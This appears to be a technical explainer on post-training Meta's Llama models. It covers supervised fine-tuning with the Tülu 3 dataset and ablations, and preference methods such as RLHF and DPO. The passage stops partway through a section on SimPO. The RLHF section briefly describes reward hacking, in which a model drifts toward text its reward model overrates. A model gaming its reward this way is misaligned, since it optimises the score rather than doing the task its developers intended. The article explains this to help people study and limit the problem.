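# Post-training Llama models: how open researchers add capabilities to released weights

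## What Meta released and what post-training changes

Llama is a family of large language models that Meta released between 2023 and 2025. Large language models take in text and produce more text, and they power chatbots such as ChatGPT. Unlike OpenAI, which keeps its strongest models on its own computers, Meta let people download Llama, so anyone with enough hardware could run the models and train them further.

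Post-training is all the training that comes after a model's main course of text prediction, and it is meant to change how the model behaves or what it can do. Meta does its own post-training before a release, and universities, companies, non-profit institutes and hobbyists have added more afterward. The most fully documented case is Tülu 3, a set of models that the Allen Institute for AI, a non-profit laboratory in Seattle, built from Llama 3.1. The institute published the models with their training data and code, starting in November 2024.

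### Weights and text prediction

People who download a model get mostly a long list of weights (also called parameters), the learned numbers it uses to turn input into output by multiplying and adding. Llama 3.1 8B has about eight billion of them, hence the name. At the usual 16 bits per weight, they fill about 16 gigabytes, while those of the largest version, 405B, fill about 810. Storing weights less precisely saves space. Muse Glimmer, a newer Meta model with 30 billion parameters, would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory. Meta's engineers got it below 20, mainly by storing each weight in four bits, according to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-source Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026).

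The weights start out random, and training sets them. Software first cuts the training text into tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. At each point in the text the model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The training program looks up which token really did come next and computes a loss:

loss = −log p(next token | all tokens before it)

Suppose the text is "The capital of France is Paris" and the model gives "Paris" a probability of 0.25. The loss, using natural logarithms, is 1.39. The program works out whether slightly increasing each weight would raise or lower the loss, then adjusts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. When the probability of "Paris" reaches 0.5, the loss is 0.69. Meta repeated this over roughly 15 trillion tokens for Llama 3.1. The weights come to encode a good deal of grammar and geography without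 anyone entering either by hand, because both help with prediction.

Pretraining takes most of the computing. *The Llama 4 Herd* (2026), an independent survey of what Meta has published about Llama 4, reports that pretraining the smaller of the two released models took 5.0 million H100-hours. An H100-hour is one hour's use of one Nvidia H100 processor. Few outside groups could pay for that much computing, but the released weights let researchers start where Meta's training stopped.

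### Base and instruct versions

A model that has had only this training is a base model, and all it does is continue text. Given the prompt "How do I get a coffee stain out of a wool jumper?", a base model may well continue with "How do I get candle wax out of a carpet?" and several similar questions, because many web pages that contain such a line are lists of household questions. It may also produce an answer, or a forum user's complaint about the jumper. An instruct version, which is the same model after post-training, answers the person with advice to blot the stain, dab it with cool water and a little mild detergent, and dry the jumper flat.

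The base model's weights may well contain the information needed to answer a question. If the user types "Question:" before the question and "Answer:" after it, the most likely continuation is an answer, often a usable one. Post-training makes these labels unnecessary. Chat software puts the user's words between special marker tokens, and post-training makes the model likely to follow them with a helpful reply and then stop. It also makes the model likely to refuse certain requests, which accounts for most of a released model's safety behaviour.

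Meta published scores for the base and instruct versions of Llama 4, and *The Llama 4 Herd* reproduces them. For the smaller model, the instruct version scored 88.8% on ChartQA, a test of questions about charts, up from 83.4% for the base version, and 94.4% on DocVQA, which asks about scanned documents, up from 89.4%. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice exam across many subjects, rose much more, from 58.2% to 74.3%. But on MMLU-Pro, Meta gave the base model five worked examples in the prompt and the instruct model none, and reported the two results under different scoring measures, so the 16-point difference doesn't isolate the effect of post-training.

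### What the weights allow, and what Meta kept back

The usual alternative to downloading a model is an API, an interface through which a customer sends text to a company's computers and gets text back. Some companies also sell fine-tuning this way, but they decide which methods and data to allow, and they keep the altered weights. Someone who has the weights can change any of them by any method. They can also record the model's activations, the values it computes between input and output, which researchers need to study how it arrives at an answer.

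A downloaded copy also stays the same, whereas a company can change a hosted model and decide how long old versions stay available. Willison (2026), a software developer who keeps dated notes on Meta's models, logged three updates to the hosted Muse Spark model between its release in April 2026 and early September. The Llama 3.1 files from July 2024 still contain the model people tested then, so researchers can repeat experiments on it. However, Meta cannot recall a release or fix faults in copies people already have.

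"Open-weight" is the accurate term for Llama models because Meta released the weights but not everything used to make them. It published neither Llama 3.1's pretraining text nor the examples it used for post-training. For Llama 4, it named only the kinds of data it used: public and licensed material, plus information from its own products, including public Instagram and Facebook posts and people's exchanges with its Meta AI assistant. Withholding such details is normal. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none gave the account of its training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition of open-source AI requires.

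Without Meta's training data, outsiders cannot check whether a test's questions were already in Llama's training text, a problem called contamination. They also cannot rebuild Meta's instruct model from the base model. A group that wants to post-train Llama can either start from the instruct model and inherit training it cannot inspect, or start from the base model and supply every example itself. Tülu 3 is valuable as evidence largely because the Allen Institute started from the base model, so the training that followed Meta's pretraining is publicly documented.

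### From Llama to Muse

| Release | Date | Parameters | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 1 | February 2023 | 7B to 65B | For approved researchers |
| Llama 2 | July 2023 | 7B, 13B, 70B | Downloadable |
| Llama 3 | April 2024 | 8B, 70B | Downloadable |
| Llama 3.1 | July 2024 | 8B, 70B, 405B | Downloadable |
| Llama 3.2 | September 2024 | 1B, 3B, 11B, 90B | Downloadable |
| Llama 3.3 | December 2024 | 70B | Downloadable, instruct only |
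| Llama 4 | April 2025 | 109B (Scout), 400B (Maverick) | Downloadable |
| Muse Spark | April 2026 | Undisclosed | Not released |
| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | 30B | Downloadable |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816B | Downloadable |

Meta intended the first Llama for researchers who applied for access, but someone posted the weights publicly within about a week. From Llama 2 onward, the licence allowed most commercial use.

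Llama 3.3 is the most instructive release for studying post-training. Meta released only an instruct version and credited its gains to newer post-training methods. In Meta's own tests, this 70B model scored 33.3% on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, while the instruct version of Llama 3.1 405B, which is almost six times larger, scored 27.7%. Llama 3.3 also scored slightly higher on graduate-level science questions (50.5% to 49.0%). But the 405B model led by 4.5 points on MMLU-Pro, so better post-training did not make up for the size difference on every test.

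Llama 4 switched to a mixture-of-experts architecture, in which each token passes through only 17 billion of Scout's 109 billion weights, or 17 billion of Maverick's 400 billion. This saves computation but not memory, since all the weights normally have to be loaded. Independent testers found the models middling at best, and Meta had taken some of its advertised scores from specially tuned versions that it did not release, as Williams (2026) recounts in *Meta is back in the LLM game after a year-long break*. Meta also previewed a far larger model, Behemoth, but did not release it, and after Llama 4 it released no language models for a year.

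Meta returned on 8 April 2026 with a closed model, Muse Spark, and did not disclose its size, architecture or training data. *Life After Llama*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, noted that this worried developers who had built on Llama. According to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026), Meta went back to open models on 10 August with Muse Glimmer, which it had trained on data generated by the Muse Spark models, and promised to open the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks.

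Muse Spark Open followed on 15 October. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active for any one token. Meta invites developers to tune the model further in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026), and says that it gave this version additional safety post-training because the weights would be public. One of the main questions about open weights is how well such training survives further tuning by others.

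### Llama's place among open models in 2026

By then most developers had moved to other models, above all to Alibaba's Qwen family. The fullest figures come from *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026), which tracked about 1,500 models on Hugging Face, the website where most open models appear. Qwen passed Llama in total downloads in September 2025. By March 2026, Qwen had 942.1 million downloads and Llama had 476.0 million.

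Derivatives, which are models made by training or adapting an existing one, are a better indicator of where open researchers work. Meta's share of new derivatives peaked at 44% in August 2024, just after Llama 3.1 came out, and had dropped to 11% by February 2026. Qwen's share rose from 1% in January 2024 to 69%.

Later counts also show more derivatives of Qwen than of Llama. In August 2026 Hugging Face counted 151,448 Qwen derivatives, 4.7 times the Llama total, in a passage quoted by Constellation Research. That implies about 32,000 for Llama. By the end of November the Qwen figure was above 170,000, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *Hugging Face报告：中国模型领跑全球开源AI，性能落后闭源模型2至5个月* (2026). Alibaba claims over 300,000, as Rai (2026) reported in *Alibaba AI models hit 3 billion downloads, passing Meta, Google*. The totals may differ because Alibaba and Hugging Face define derivatives differently.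 Hugging Face's *The Future of the Global Open-Source AI Ecosystem* reports 113,000 models with Qwen as their base in mid-2025, but more than 200,000 repositories with a Qwen tag.

These numbers are all approximate. Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a "download", so automated software tests inflate the totals. Lambert (2026), in *How big is the open model economy today?*, calls all such measurements "incredibly imprecise". Still, the shift to Qwen is far too large to be a result of imprecise counting.

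Lambert's newsletter, Interconnects, went further in *8 plots that explain the state of open models*, writing that "2025 saw the end of Llama". That looks about right for commercial use. On OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many models, Meta's share of the traffic to leading open models fell from 37.4% in January 2025 to zero by August. Llama's decline has been slower in research. Lambert and Brand found in May 2026 that Llama 3.1 8B Instruct was still the most downloaded model of its size, with 152.4 million downloads, and that the 70B version led its own size class. Running totals favour older models because they have been available for longer, but Williams also describes the Llama 3 series as still popular with researchers.

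Researchers probably choose Llama 3.1 for practical reasons. It comes in base and instruct versions at three sizes, and the smallest runs on a single graphics card. It uses every weight to process every token, which makes it simpler to train than a mixture of experts. Researchers can also compare a new method with results from two years of published experiments on the model. A newer model would score higher, but there would be fewer earlier results to compare against.

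### Three senses of "new capability"

Groups that post-train Llama often report that the model has gained a capability, and they can mean quite different things by it.

Sometimes post-training makes an existing behaviour reliable. In the coffee stain example, the base model could already produce an answer if the prompt was framed the right way, but the instruct version does so almost every time, however the user words the question. Improvements in keeping to a requested length, or in returning data in the exact format another program expects, are usually of this kind.

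In other cases the model has become more accurate at a skill and solves a larger share of mathematics or programming problems. Accuracy and reliability are hard to distinguish by score alone. If a model solved a problem in two tries out of ten before training and solves it in nine afterwards, its score rises steeply, even though it could already solve the problem. A base model may also reach the right answer but keep writing, so that the grading program fails to find the answer and gives no credit. Training that only teaches the model to stop will then look like a gain in mathematical ability.

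The clearest kind of new capability is an input or a language that the model could not handle before. Llama 3.1 accepts only text, so Meta's tables give it no score on ChartQA, a benchmark of questions about chart images, and no prompt can make it read an image. Adding image input requires attaching a component that converts images into a form the language model can process, then training the two to work together. Languages are less clear-cut. Meta lists eight that Llama 3.1 supports, but web text contains small amounts of many others, and the model can write some of them badly. Whether training on more Estonian adds a language or improves one depends on how well the model must already write Estonian for that to count as an existing capability.

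## Supervised fine-tuning: teaching by example responses

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example responses to example prompts. One example might pair the coffee stain question with good cleaning instructions. Training on it makes the model more likely to give similar instructions when someone asks. SFT is usually the first stage of post-training, and many small projects use only this stage because it needs little beyond the weights, a file of examples and a few hours of computing.

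### Alpaca, Vicuna and the imitation critique

When the first Llama came out in early 2023, the main obstacle to fine-tuning it was getting examples, since paying people to write tens of thousands of good responses is expensive. For *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) at Stanford had a stronger model write them. They started with 175 human-written pairs of instructions and responses and prompted OpenAI's text-davinci-003 with samples of these to produce more, which gave them 52,000 examples for less than $500. Fine-tuning Llama 7B on these examples took three hours on eight Nvidia A100 processors and cost under $100. Five of the authors then compared answers from Alpaca and text-davinci-003 without knowing which model had produced which. Alpaca won 90 of the comparisons and text-davinci-003 won 89.

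Others quickly copied the idea of training on a stronger model's outputs, a form of distillation. Later the same month, researchers from Berkeley and several other universities fine-tuned Llama 13B on about 70,000 conversations that ChatGPT users had posted on the website ShareGPT. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that this cost about $300 and that the resulting model reached more than 90% of ChatGPT's quality. That percentage is based on GPT-4's scoring of both models' answers to 80 questions, which gave Vicuna 638 points and ChatGPT 693. The team called this evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and noted that GPT-4 was a poor judge of mathematics and code.

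Two months later, another Berkeley group argued in *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs* (Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues, 2023) that such results were misleading. They fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama models on up to 150 million tokens of ChatGPT conversations, many of them from ShareGPT. Paid raters judged about 70% of the best model's answers to be at least as good as ChatGPT's. But on tests of factual knowledge, programming and exam questions, the fine-tuned models did no better than their base models, and sometimes worse.

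The training had mostly changed the models' style. When ChatGPT answered a question with a list, the original Llama also used a list 13% of the time, and the most heavily trained version 81%. A second ChatGPT answer to the same question did so 83% of the time. The share of answers with an authoritative tone rose from 57% to 98%. A rater without expert knowledge or time to check could easily prefer a wrong answer that was confident and well organised.

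Training on a narrower set of examples worked better than training on the broad mix of conversations. On Natural Questions, a test of short factual questions, Llama 7B scored 17 before fine-tuning and 10 after training on the broad mix. The team then had ChatGPT write 6,000 questions and answers like those in the test. After training on these, the 7B model scored 22 and the 13B model rose from 20 to 27, compared with 31 for ChatGPT. Format probably explains some of these differences, since the test requires an exact match with a short reference answer and the model had learned from the conversations to reply in paragraphs.

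Gudibande and colleagues concluded that fine-tuning mainly helps a model use knowledge it already has, and that open developers would gain more from better base models than from more imitation data. However, their results did not rule out that training on one skill at a time could work, and this is largely what the Tülu 3 team later did.

### From a conversation to a loss

A model processes a single sequence of tokens, so the training program must join each prompt and response into one text, following rules called the chat template. The download page for the Allen Institute's (Ai2's) fine-tuned model, *Llama 3.1 Tulu 3 8B SFT*, gives a template that puts one marker before the user's words, a different marker before the response, and an end-of-text token after it. Because every response in the training examples ends with that token, the model becomes likely to produce it when an answer is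 complete, and the chat software stops generating text when it appears.

Small details of the template can affect scores. In *Tülu 3*, Lambert, Morrison and colleagues (2024) tried five templates on an early version of their data, and average scores ranged from 51.6 to 53.0. The highest-scoring template replaced a line break after the response with an end-of-text token. The team chose one that scored 52.8 because it fitted better with the later training stages.

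The loss is the same as in pretraining, except that the program counts only the tokens of the response. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives the usual formula, which in the notation used earlier is:

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(y₁ | x) + log p(y₂ | x, y₁) + … + log p(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)]

Here x is the prompt and y₁ to yₙ are the tokens of the response. The prompt still affects every probability, but the model isn't trained to write prompts, since the user does that. In a conversation with several turns, the program can compute the loss on all of the assistant's replies and leave out everything the user wrote, as the Vicuna team did.

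Suppose a response has three tokens and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.25. Their losses are 0.69, 0.22 and 1.39, which add up to 2.30 and average 0.77. The total is the negative logarithm of 0.1, the probability of the whole response (0.5 × 0.8 × 0.25). Lowering the loss therefore makes the whole example response more likely.

During SFT, the model calculates each token's probability from the example's earlier tokens, even where it would have written something different, so it gets no practice in continuing from its own mistakes. SFT also treats the example as the only right answer. It gives no credit for an equally good reply in other words, and it trains the model to reproduce any errors in the example.

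### The loss-averaging fault

The Tülu 3 team found a fault in how their software combined the losses from several responses. Models trained with their own code scored lower than models trained in other setups, such as on Google's TPU chips. The team traced most of the gap to Transformers, Hugging Face's widely used software library.

Training programs adjust the weights once per batch of examples. A graphics processor often lacks the memory for a whole batch, so the program feeds in a few examples at a time and combines the results before adjusting the weights. This technique, gradient accumulation, is supposed to have the same effect as processing the whole batch at once. But the library averaged the loss within each portion and then averaged those averages.

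Take a batch of two responses, one with 10 tokens and a total loss of 20, the other with 90 tokens and a total loss of 90. The two methods give different results:

processed together: (20 + 90) / (10 + 90) = 1.1

processed separately: (20/10 + 90/90) / 2 = 1.5

In the pooled calculation, every token has a weight of 1/100. In the separate one, each token has a weight of 1/20 in the short response and 1/180 in the long one, so tokens in the short response count nine times as much. Engineers chose the portion size to suit their hardware, unaware that it also changed how much the model learned from short and long responses. Training across several processors caused a similar problem.

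Weighting every response equally can be reasonable, but here the weighting depended on a memory setting. The team instead added up the losses without dividing, which makes every token count equally on any hardware. In early tests, this generally improved scores as well. Because it also made the loss much larger, the team had to look for a new learning rate.

### Learning rate and epochs

The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights. A rate that is too low barely changes the model, while one that is too high can damage abilities the model gained in pretraining. After a search, Lambert and colleagues settled on 5 × 10⁻⁶ for the 8B model and 2 × 10⁻⁶ for the 70B. The rate rose over the first 3% of training and then declined steadily. The 8B model trained on batches of 128 examples for two epochs, or passes through the data, which took about 14,700 updates.

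Other projects use quite different learning rates. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) reports a constant rate of 2 × 10⁻⁵ for both Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. The researchers set aside a tenth of the prompts and measured the loss on them after each epoch. In every run, the loss was lowest after the first epoch. After that, the models fit the training examples more closely but got worse at predicting new ones. The Tülu 3 team saw no further improvement after two epochs.

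Long worked reasoning may be an exception. *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) reports that Qwen3 and Olmo 3 base models did better on competition mathematics and graduate-level science questions after several passes over a small set of step-by-step reasoning examples than after one pass over a larger set. The sets ranged from 200 to 51,200 examples. The best number of passes varies by dataset, so most groups save a copy of the model after each pass and keep the best one.

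### How Tülu 3 built its dataset

The Tülu 3 team began by listing the skills they wanted the model to have, including mathematics, programming, general chat and following precise instructions. They trained Llama 3.1 on the dataset from their previous project, Tülu 2, to see which skills lagged, then collected data for those. From about 23 million candidate prompts, nearly all from one mathematics collection, they used 939,344 for SFT.

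| Skill | Examples | Share | Main sources |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | 36% | Persona prompts and two public collections |
| Programming | 142,275 | 15% | A public collection and persona prompts |
| General chat | 116,872 | 12% | WildChat, real users' conversations with GPT-4 |
| Safety and refusals | 110,983 | 12% | The institute's earlier safety datasets |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | 11% | FLAN v2, a compilation of older language tasks |
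| Multilingual | 100,000 | 11% | Aya, a public multilingual collection |
| Precise instructions | 29,980 | 3% | Persona prompts |

According to Ai2's announcement of *Tülu 3* (2024), 57% of the prompts came from public sources and 43% were synthetic. The team checked the licence of each public dataset and removed any test questions they found. They used WildChat instead of ShareGPT, the source of Vicuna's training data, because ShareGPT's users had never agreed to have their conversations released or used for training.

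GPT-4o wrote most of the synthetic prompts. A model that gets the same request thousands of times tends to return the same few ideas, so the team varied the request with personas, which are short descriptions of imaginary people. They took about 250,000 personas from Persona Hub, a public collection. The first request for each problem combined a persona, such as a machine learning researcher who works on neural networks, with an instruction to create a mathematics or programming problem specific to that person. A second request produced the solution. The team ended up with about 220,000 mathematics problems and 35,000 programming problems.

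The precise instructions are requests that a program can check, for example that an answer contain exactly three paragraphs. The team wrote 33 sample instructions by hand, covering 25 kinds of constraint taken from IFEval, the benchmark they were using to measure this skill. They then gave GPT-4o one sample and one persona at a time. The model therefore practised the same types of constraint as the test, though not the same questions, so its IFEval score may overstate how well it handles other types.

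The Tülu 3 team kept a public dataset's existing responses if a person or a leading model had written them. GPT-4o generated most of the rest, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet generated the Python programs for the persona problems. Much of the SFT data is therefore distilled from other models, as in Alpaca, but from much stronger ones and with far more attention to particular skills.

To decide on proportions, the team first trained a separate model for each skill and scored it only on that skill, which gave them a rough upper limit to aim for. They then merged the best skill-specific mixes and kept adjusting the result, adding data where the combined model fell short and cutting back the largest datasets. They could repeat this because SFT of an 8B model takes fairly little compute, with the final run using 192 H100-hours.

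For 8B models, the Tülu 3 data raised the average over twelve tests from 48.3 with the Tülu 2 mix to 60.1. Scores rose from 60.4 to 76.2 on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, from 14.0 to 31.5 on MATH, which uses competition problems, and from 42.3 to 72.8 on IFEval. But a general-purpose mix involves compromises. RLHFlow SFT V2, another open SFT model of the same size, beat Tülu 3 on both mathematics tests, with 81.6 on GSM8K and 35.7 on MATH, but scored only 52.7 on IFEval and less than half of Tülu 3's score on safety.

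### What happened when they removed data

The team then ran ablations, retraining the 8B model several times and leaving out one part of the data each time. In the table, AlpacaEval 2 measures how often an AI judge prefers the model's chat responses to those of a reference model.

| Training data | Average | GSM8K | MATH | IFEval | AlpacaEval 2 | Safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full mix | 60.1 | 76.2 | 31.5 | 72.8 | 12.4 | 93.1 |
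| Without mathematics | 58.2 | 64.1 | 23.5 | 70.6 | 12.0 | 93.5 |
| Without persona data | 58.6 | 76.8 | 30.1 | 53.6 | 13.5 | 93.9 |
| Without safety data | 58.0 | 76.9 | 32.6 | 71.0 | 12.4 | 74.7 |
| Without WildChat | 58.9 | 75.8 | 31.8 | 70.1 | 7.5 | 95.2 |

Leaving out the mathematics data lowered scores by 12 points on GSM8K and 8 on MATH, and had little effect on the other scores. Leaving out the safety data lowered the safety score by 18 points. No other score changed by more than two points, which is about as much as chance could produce between runs. The team called safety data "generally orthogonal" to the rest. At least at this stage, teaching the model to refuse harmful requests did not make it noticeably worse at anything else they measured. Even without the safety data, the model scored 74.7 on safety, probably in part because responses from GPT-4 and GPT-4o elsewhere in the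 mix include refusals. In 2023, Gudibande and colleagues similarly found that models that imitated ChatGPT became less toxic.

The persona data mainly improved instruction following. Without it, IFEval dropped by 19 points, which accounts for the whole fall in the average. MATH fell by only 1.4 points and programming scores by about two. GSM8K was slightly higher without the persona data, although Lambert and colleagues write that the data improved every skill it targeted. So about 30,000 precise-instruction examples produced most of the benefit, while the 220,000 persona mathematics problems added little to the public mathematics data already in the mix. The persona problems might have helped more if the public collections had been smaller.

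These results answer part of the imitation critique by showing that examples written by stronger models can raise scores on mathematics and instruction following if they target those skills. But the critique's other claim, that the base model matters more, is well supported. When the team trained different base models on the same full mix, Qwen 2.5 7B scored 49.4 on MATH, while Llama 3.1 8B scored 31.5. That 18-point gap is more than twice what all the mathematics examples had added to Llama's score. Llama 3.1 70B reached 53.7, and a version of Qwen 2.5 7B with extra mathematical pretraining reached 56.4.

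A much larger set of experiments supports this. In *Massive Supervised Fine-tuning Experiments*, Harada, Yamauchi and colleagues (2025) trained 1,070 models from twelve base models, including Llama 3 8B. When they compared 757 of these models by the probabilities each assigned to the same test material, the models grouped almost perfectly by base model and only weakly by fine-tuning data.

After SFT alone, Tülu 3 8B also scored below Meta's instruct version of the same base model on several tests. Meta's version scored 83.4 on GSM8K and 42.5 on MATH, and its 24.2 on AlpacaEval 2 was almost double Tülu's score. Tülu scored much higher on safety, 93.1 to 75.2.

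### How many examples, and which ones

Researchers disagree about how much SFT data a model needs. In 2023, the LIMA paper popularised the view that about a thousand carefully chosen examples are enough, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* still presents this as a principle. However, when the Tülu 3 team trained on different fractions of their mix, the average score kept rising up to the full 939,344 examples, with especially large gains on GSM8K.

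Harada and colleagues compared training on 1,000 examples with training on 20,000 from the same datasets and found no consistent advantage for the larger number. They tested OLMo, Qwen and LLM-jp models, not Llama. Their results may be compatible with Tülu 3's, because the two teams added different kinds of examples. Going from 1,000 to 20,000 examples of one dataset mostly adds similar examples, and a model can learn the general habit of answering from a small number. Tülu 3's mix covers many skills, each with its own methods to learn, so a small fraction of the mix contains only a few examples of each skill.

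On a narrow task, adding more training data can quickly bring diminishing returns. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) fine-tuned Qwen-3-8B to extract overlapping, unique and conflicting information. Training on a tenth of the data raised accuracy a lot, and training on a quarter made the model competitive with Qwen-3.6-35B. The remaining three quarters added only modest gains.

Training on more data can make a model less accurate on factual questions. *Analyzing the Effects of Supervised Fine-Tuning on Model Knowledge* (2025) trained Llama 3 8B and four other models on sets of between 60 and 1,920 examples, sorted by how well the model already knew the material. Accuracy peaked at 240 examples and often fell significantly after that. With 1,920 examples, the outcome depended heavily on how well the model had known the material beforehand. An argument by OpenAI co-founder John Schulman,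 cited by Gudibande and colleagues, may explain the decline. He argues that training a model on facts it doesn't know teaches it to guess confidently. Tülu 3's score on TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, also fell as the amount of data grew, though that alone doesn't show that guessing was the cause.

Prior knowledge also matters when choosing examples. Harada and colleagues found that the best predictor of improvement was a dataset's low perplexity under the base model, which mattered more than how closely the dataset's topics matched the test. Perplexity measures how unexpected a text is to a model. It is e raised to the average loss per token, so the three-token response above, with its average loss of 0.77, has a perplexity of about 2.2. In the same experiments, LIMA's hand-picked examples did no better than an equal number from Alpaca. Perplexity might explain this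 too, since text written by a language model, like Alpaca's, is often more predictable to another model than text written by people.

Other studies support using difficult examples. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) surveys this work and describes one large comparison in which the complexity of the examples mattered most, followed by their quality, while variety mainly prevented overfitting. This need not contradict the perplexity result, because each step in a long solution to a hard problem can still be fairly predictable. The survey also cites evidence that examples similar to the intended task work best when that task differs from the rest of the training data, and that difficult examples work best when the budget is large. For now, these findings are more useful for deciding which datasets to try than for predicting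 which will work best, and groups such as the Tülu 3 team still choose by training on several mixes and comparing the scores.

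## Preference optimisation: learning from better and worse responses

SFT shows a model one response to each prompt, without comparing it with others. In preference optimisation, each example contains a prompt, a response that a judge preferred and one that the judge rejected. Training makes the preferred response more likely relative to the rejected one. If the rejected answer to the coffee stain question recommends bleach, which damages wool, the pair marks that advice as worse, which SFT on the good answer alone would not do.

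The judge can be a person or another model. Comparing two answers usually takes less skill than writing a good one, so groups can often collect comparisons more easily than expert examples.

### Reward models and the KL penalty

The older method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used for the first ChatGPT. It begins with a reward model, a model that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number. Developers usually make one by adding an output layer to a copy of the SFT model. They then train it on comparisons, using a formula called the Bradley–Terry model:

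P(A preferred to B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the prompt and r is the reward. If two responses have equal rewards, the formula predicts that a judge will choose each half the time. If one response's reward is higher by one point, the probability that the judge will choose it is 0.73, and if it is higher by three points, the probability is 0.95. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the judge's actual choice. Only the difference between the rewards matters, so adding ten points to the reward of every response to a prompt would change neither the probabilities nor the loss.

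Next, the language model writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. The usual algorithm has been proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which the next section explains. However, a reward model is reliable only on text similar to what it was trained on. A language model trained hard against it may drift toward strange text that the reward model happens to overrate, a problem known as reward hacking. To limit this, developers subtract a KL penalty and maximise the average of:

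r(x, y) − β log [p(y | x) / p₀(y | x)]

In this formula, y is a response, p is its probability under the model in training, and p₀ is its probability under the starting model, normally the SFT model. The average log-ratio over the trained model's own responses is called the KL divergence. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for departing from the starting model. If training has made a response 100 times more likely, the log-ratio is 4.6, and with a β of 0.1 the penalty lowers the reward by 0.46. The penalty also helps keep the model's responses varied.

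RLHF takes a lot of computation because it generates new text throughout training and runs several models at once. In *Direct Preference Optimization*, Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) also describe it as often unstable. Their method, DPO, has the same objective but needs neither a separate reward model nor new text during training.

### Deriving DPO

The derivation starts with the model that would do best on the penalised objective if its probabilities could take any values. That model is:

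p\*(y | x) = p₀(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's starting probability by a factor that grows with its reward. Z(x) is the sum of these products over every possible response, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to 1. Suppose only two responses are possible, each with a starting probability of 0.5, and their rewards are 1 and 0. With β at 1, the products are 1.36 and 0.5, and the best probabilities are 0.73 and 0.27. Halving β weakens the penalty and changes the best probabilities to 0.88 and 0.12.

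The objective for each prompt can be rewritten in terms of p\* as β log Z(x) minus β times the KL divergence between the model in training, p, and p\*. Training cannot change Z(x), which depends only on the rewards and the starting model. The divergence is never negative and is zero only when the two models match, so the objective is highest when p equals p\*.

Nobody can compute Z(x) for a real language model, since the number of possible responses is astronomical. But rearranging the formula gives the reward in terms of probabilities:

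r(x, y) = β log [p\*(y | x) / p₀(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

The Bradley–Terry formula uses only the difference between the rewards of two responses to the same prompt. Both rewards contain the same β log Z(x), so it cancels in the subtraction. Putting the model in training in place of p\* gives the DPO loss:

loss = −log σ(β log [p(chosen | x) / p₀(chosen | x)] − β log [p(rejected | x) / p₀(rejected | x)])

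The quantity inside σ is the margin. Before training, p and p₀ are identical, so every pair has a margin of 0 and a loss of 0.69. Training lowers the loss by widening the gap between the two log-ratios. Pairs that the model currently ranks in the wrong order have the largest effect on the weights. Rafailov and colleagues found that without this weighting, a model trained to raise the probability of good responses and lower that of bad ones produced strings of repeated words.

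"Direct Preference Optimization: Your Language Model is Secretly a Reward Model" tested DPO on models of up to six billion parameters. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries of Reddit posts with summaries written by people, and preferred the DPO model's summary about 61% of the time and the PPO model's 57%. When human raters compared DPO summaries with PPO summaries, they preferred DPO's in 58% of cases.

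The derivation guarantees less than these results might suggest, because DPO learns from a fixed set of pairs and its loss contains no term for responses outside that set. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (2026), a mathematical review, warns against DPO when the pairs cover the possible answers poorly. It suggests generating new pairs from the model during training, though this makes DPO more complicated.

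DPO took a few months to catch on. In their launch post for Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues recall that no influential model used it until late 2023, when the Zephyr and Tülu 2 teams found that it needed a lower learning rate. Tülu 3 8B used a DPO learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷, a tenth of its SFT rate.

### Length bias

The log-probability of a response is a sum over its tokens, and so is its log-ratio to the starting model. A long response can therefore build up a large log-ratio from tiny changes to each token, and it also has a larger effect on the weights. Because people and AI judges both tend to favour longer answers, the chosen responses may be mostly the longer ones, and training can then make a model wordy without making it more helpful.

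Tülu 3 used a length-normalised form of DPO, which divides each log-ratio by the number of tokens in the response:

loss = −log σ((β / chosen length) × log [p(chosen | x) / p₀(chosen | x)] − (β / rejected length) × log [p(rejected | x) / p₀(rejected | x)])

Suppose that, partway through training, the log-ratio is +4 for a chosen response of 200 tokens and −2 for a rejected response of 50 tokens. The two forms give:

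plain DPO, β = 0.1: margin = 0.1 × 4 − 0.1 × (−2) = 0.6, loss = 0.44

length-normalised, β = 5: margin = 5 × (4/200) − 5 × (−2/50) = 0.3, loss = 0.55

The long chosen response supplies two thirds of the margin in plain DPO but only one third in the normalised form, where its log-ratio has risen by 0.02 per token while the rejected response's has fallen by 0.04. The normalised form needs a much larger β because per-token averages are much smaller than totals.

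Meng, Xia and Chen (2024), in *SimPO*, went further and dropped the starting model from the loss:

loss = −log σ(β × average log p per chosen token − β × average log p per rejected token − γ)

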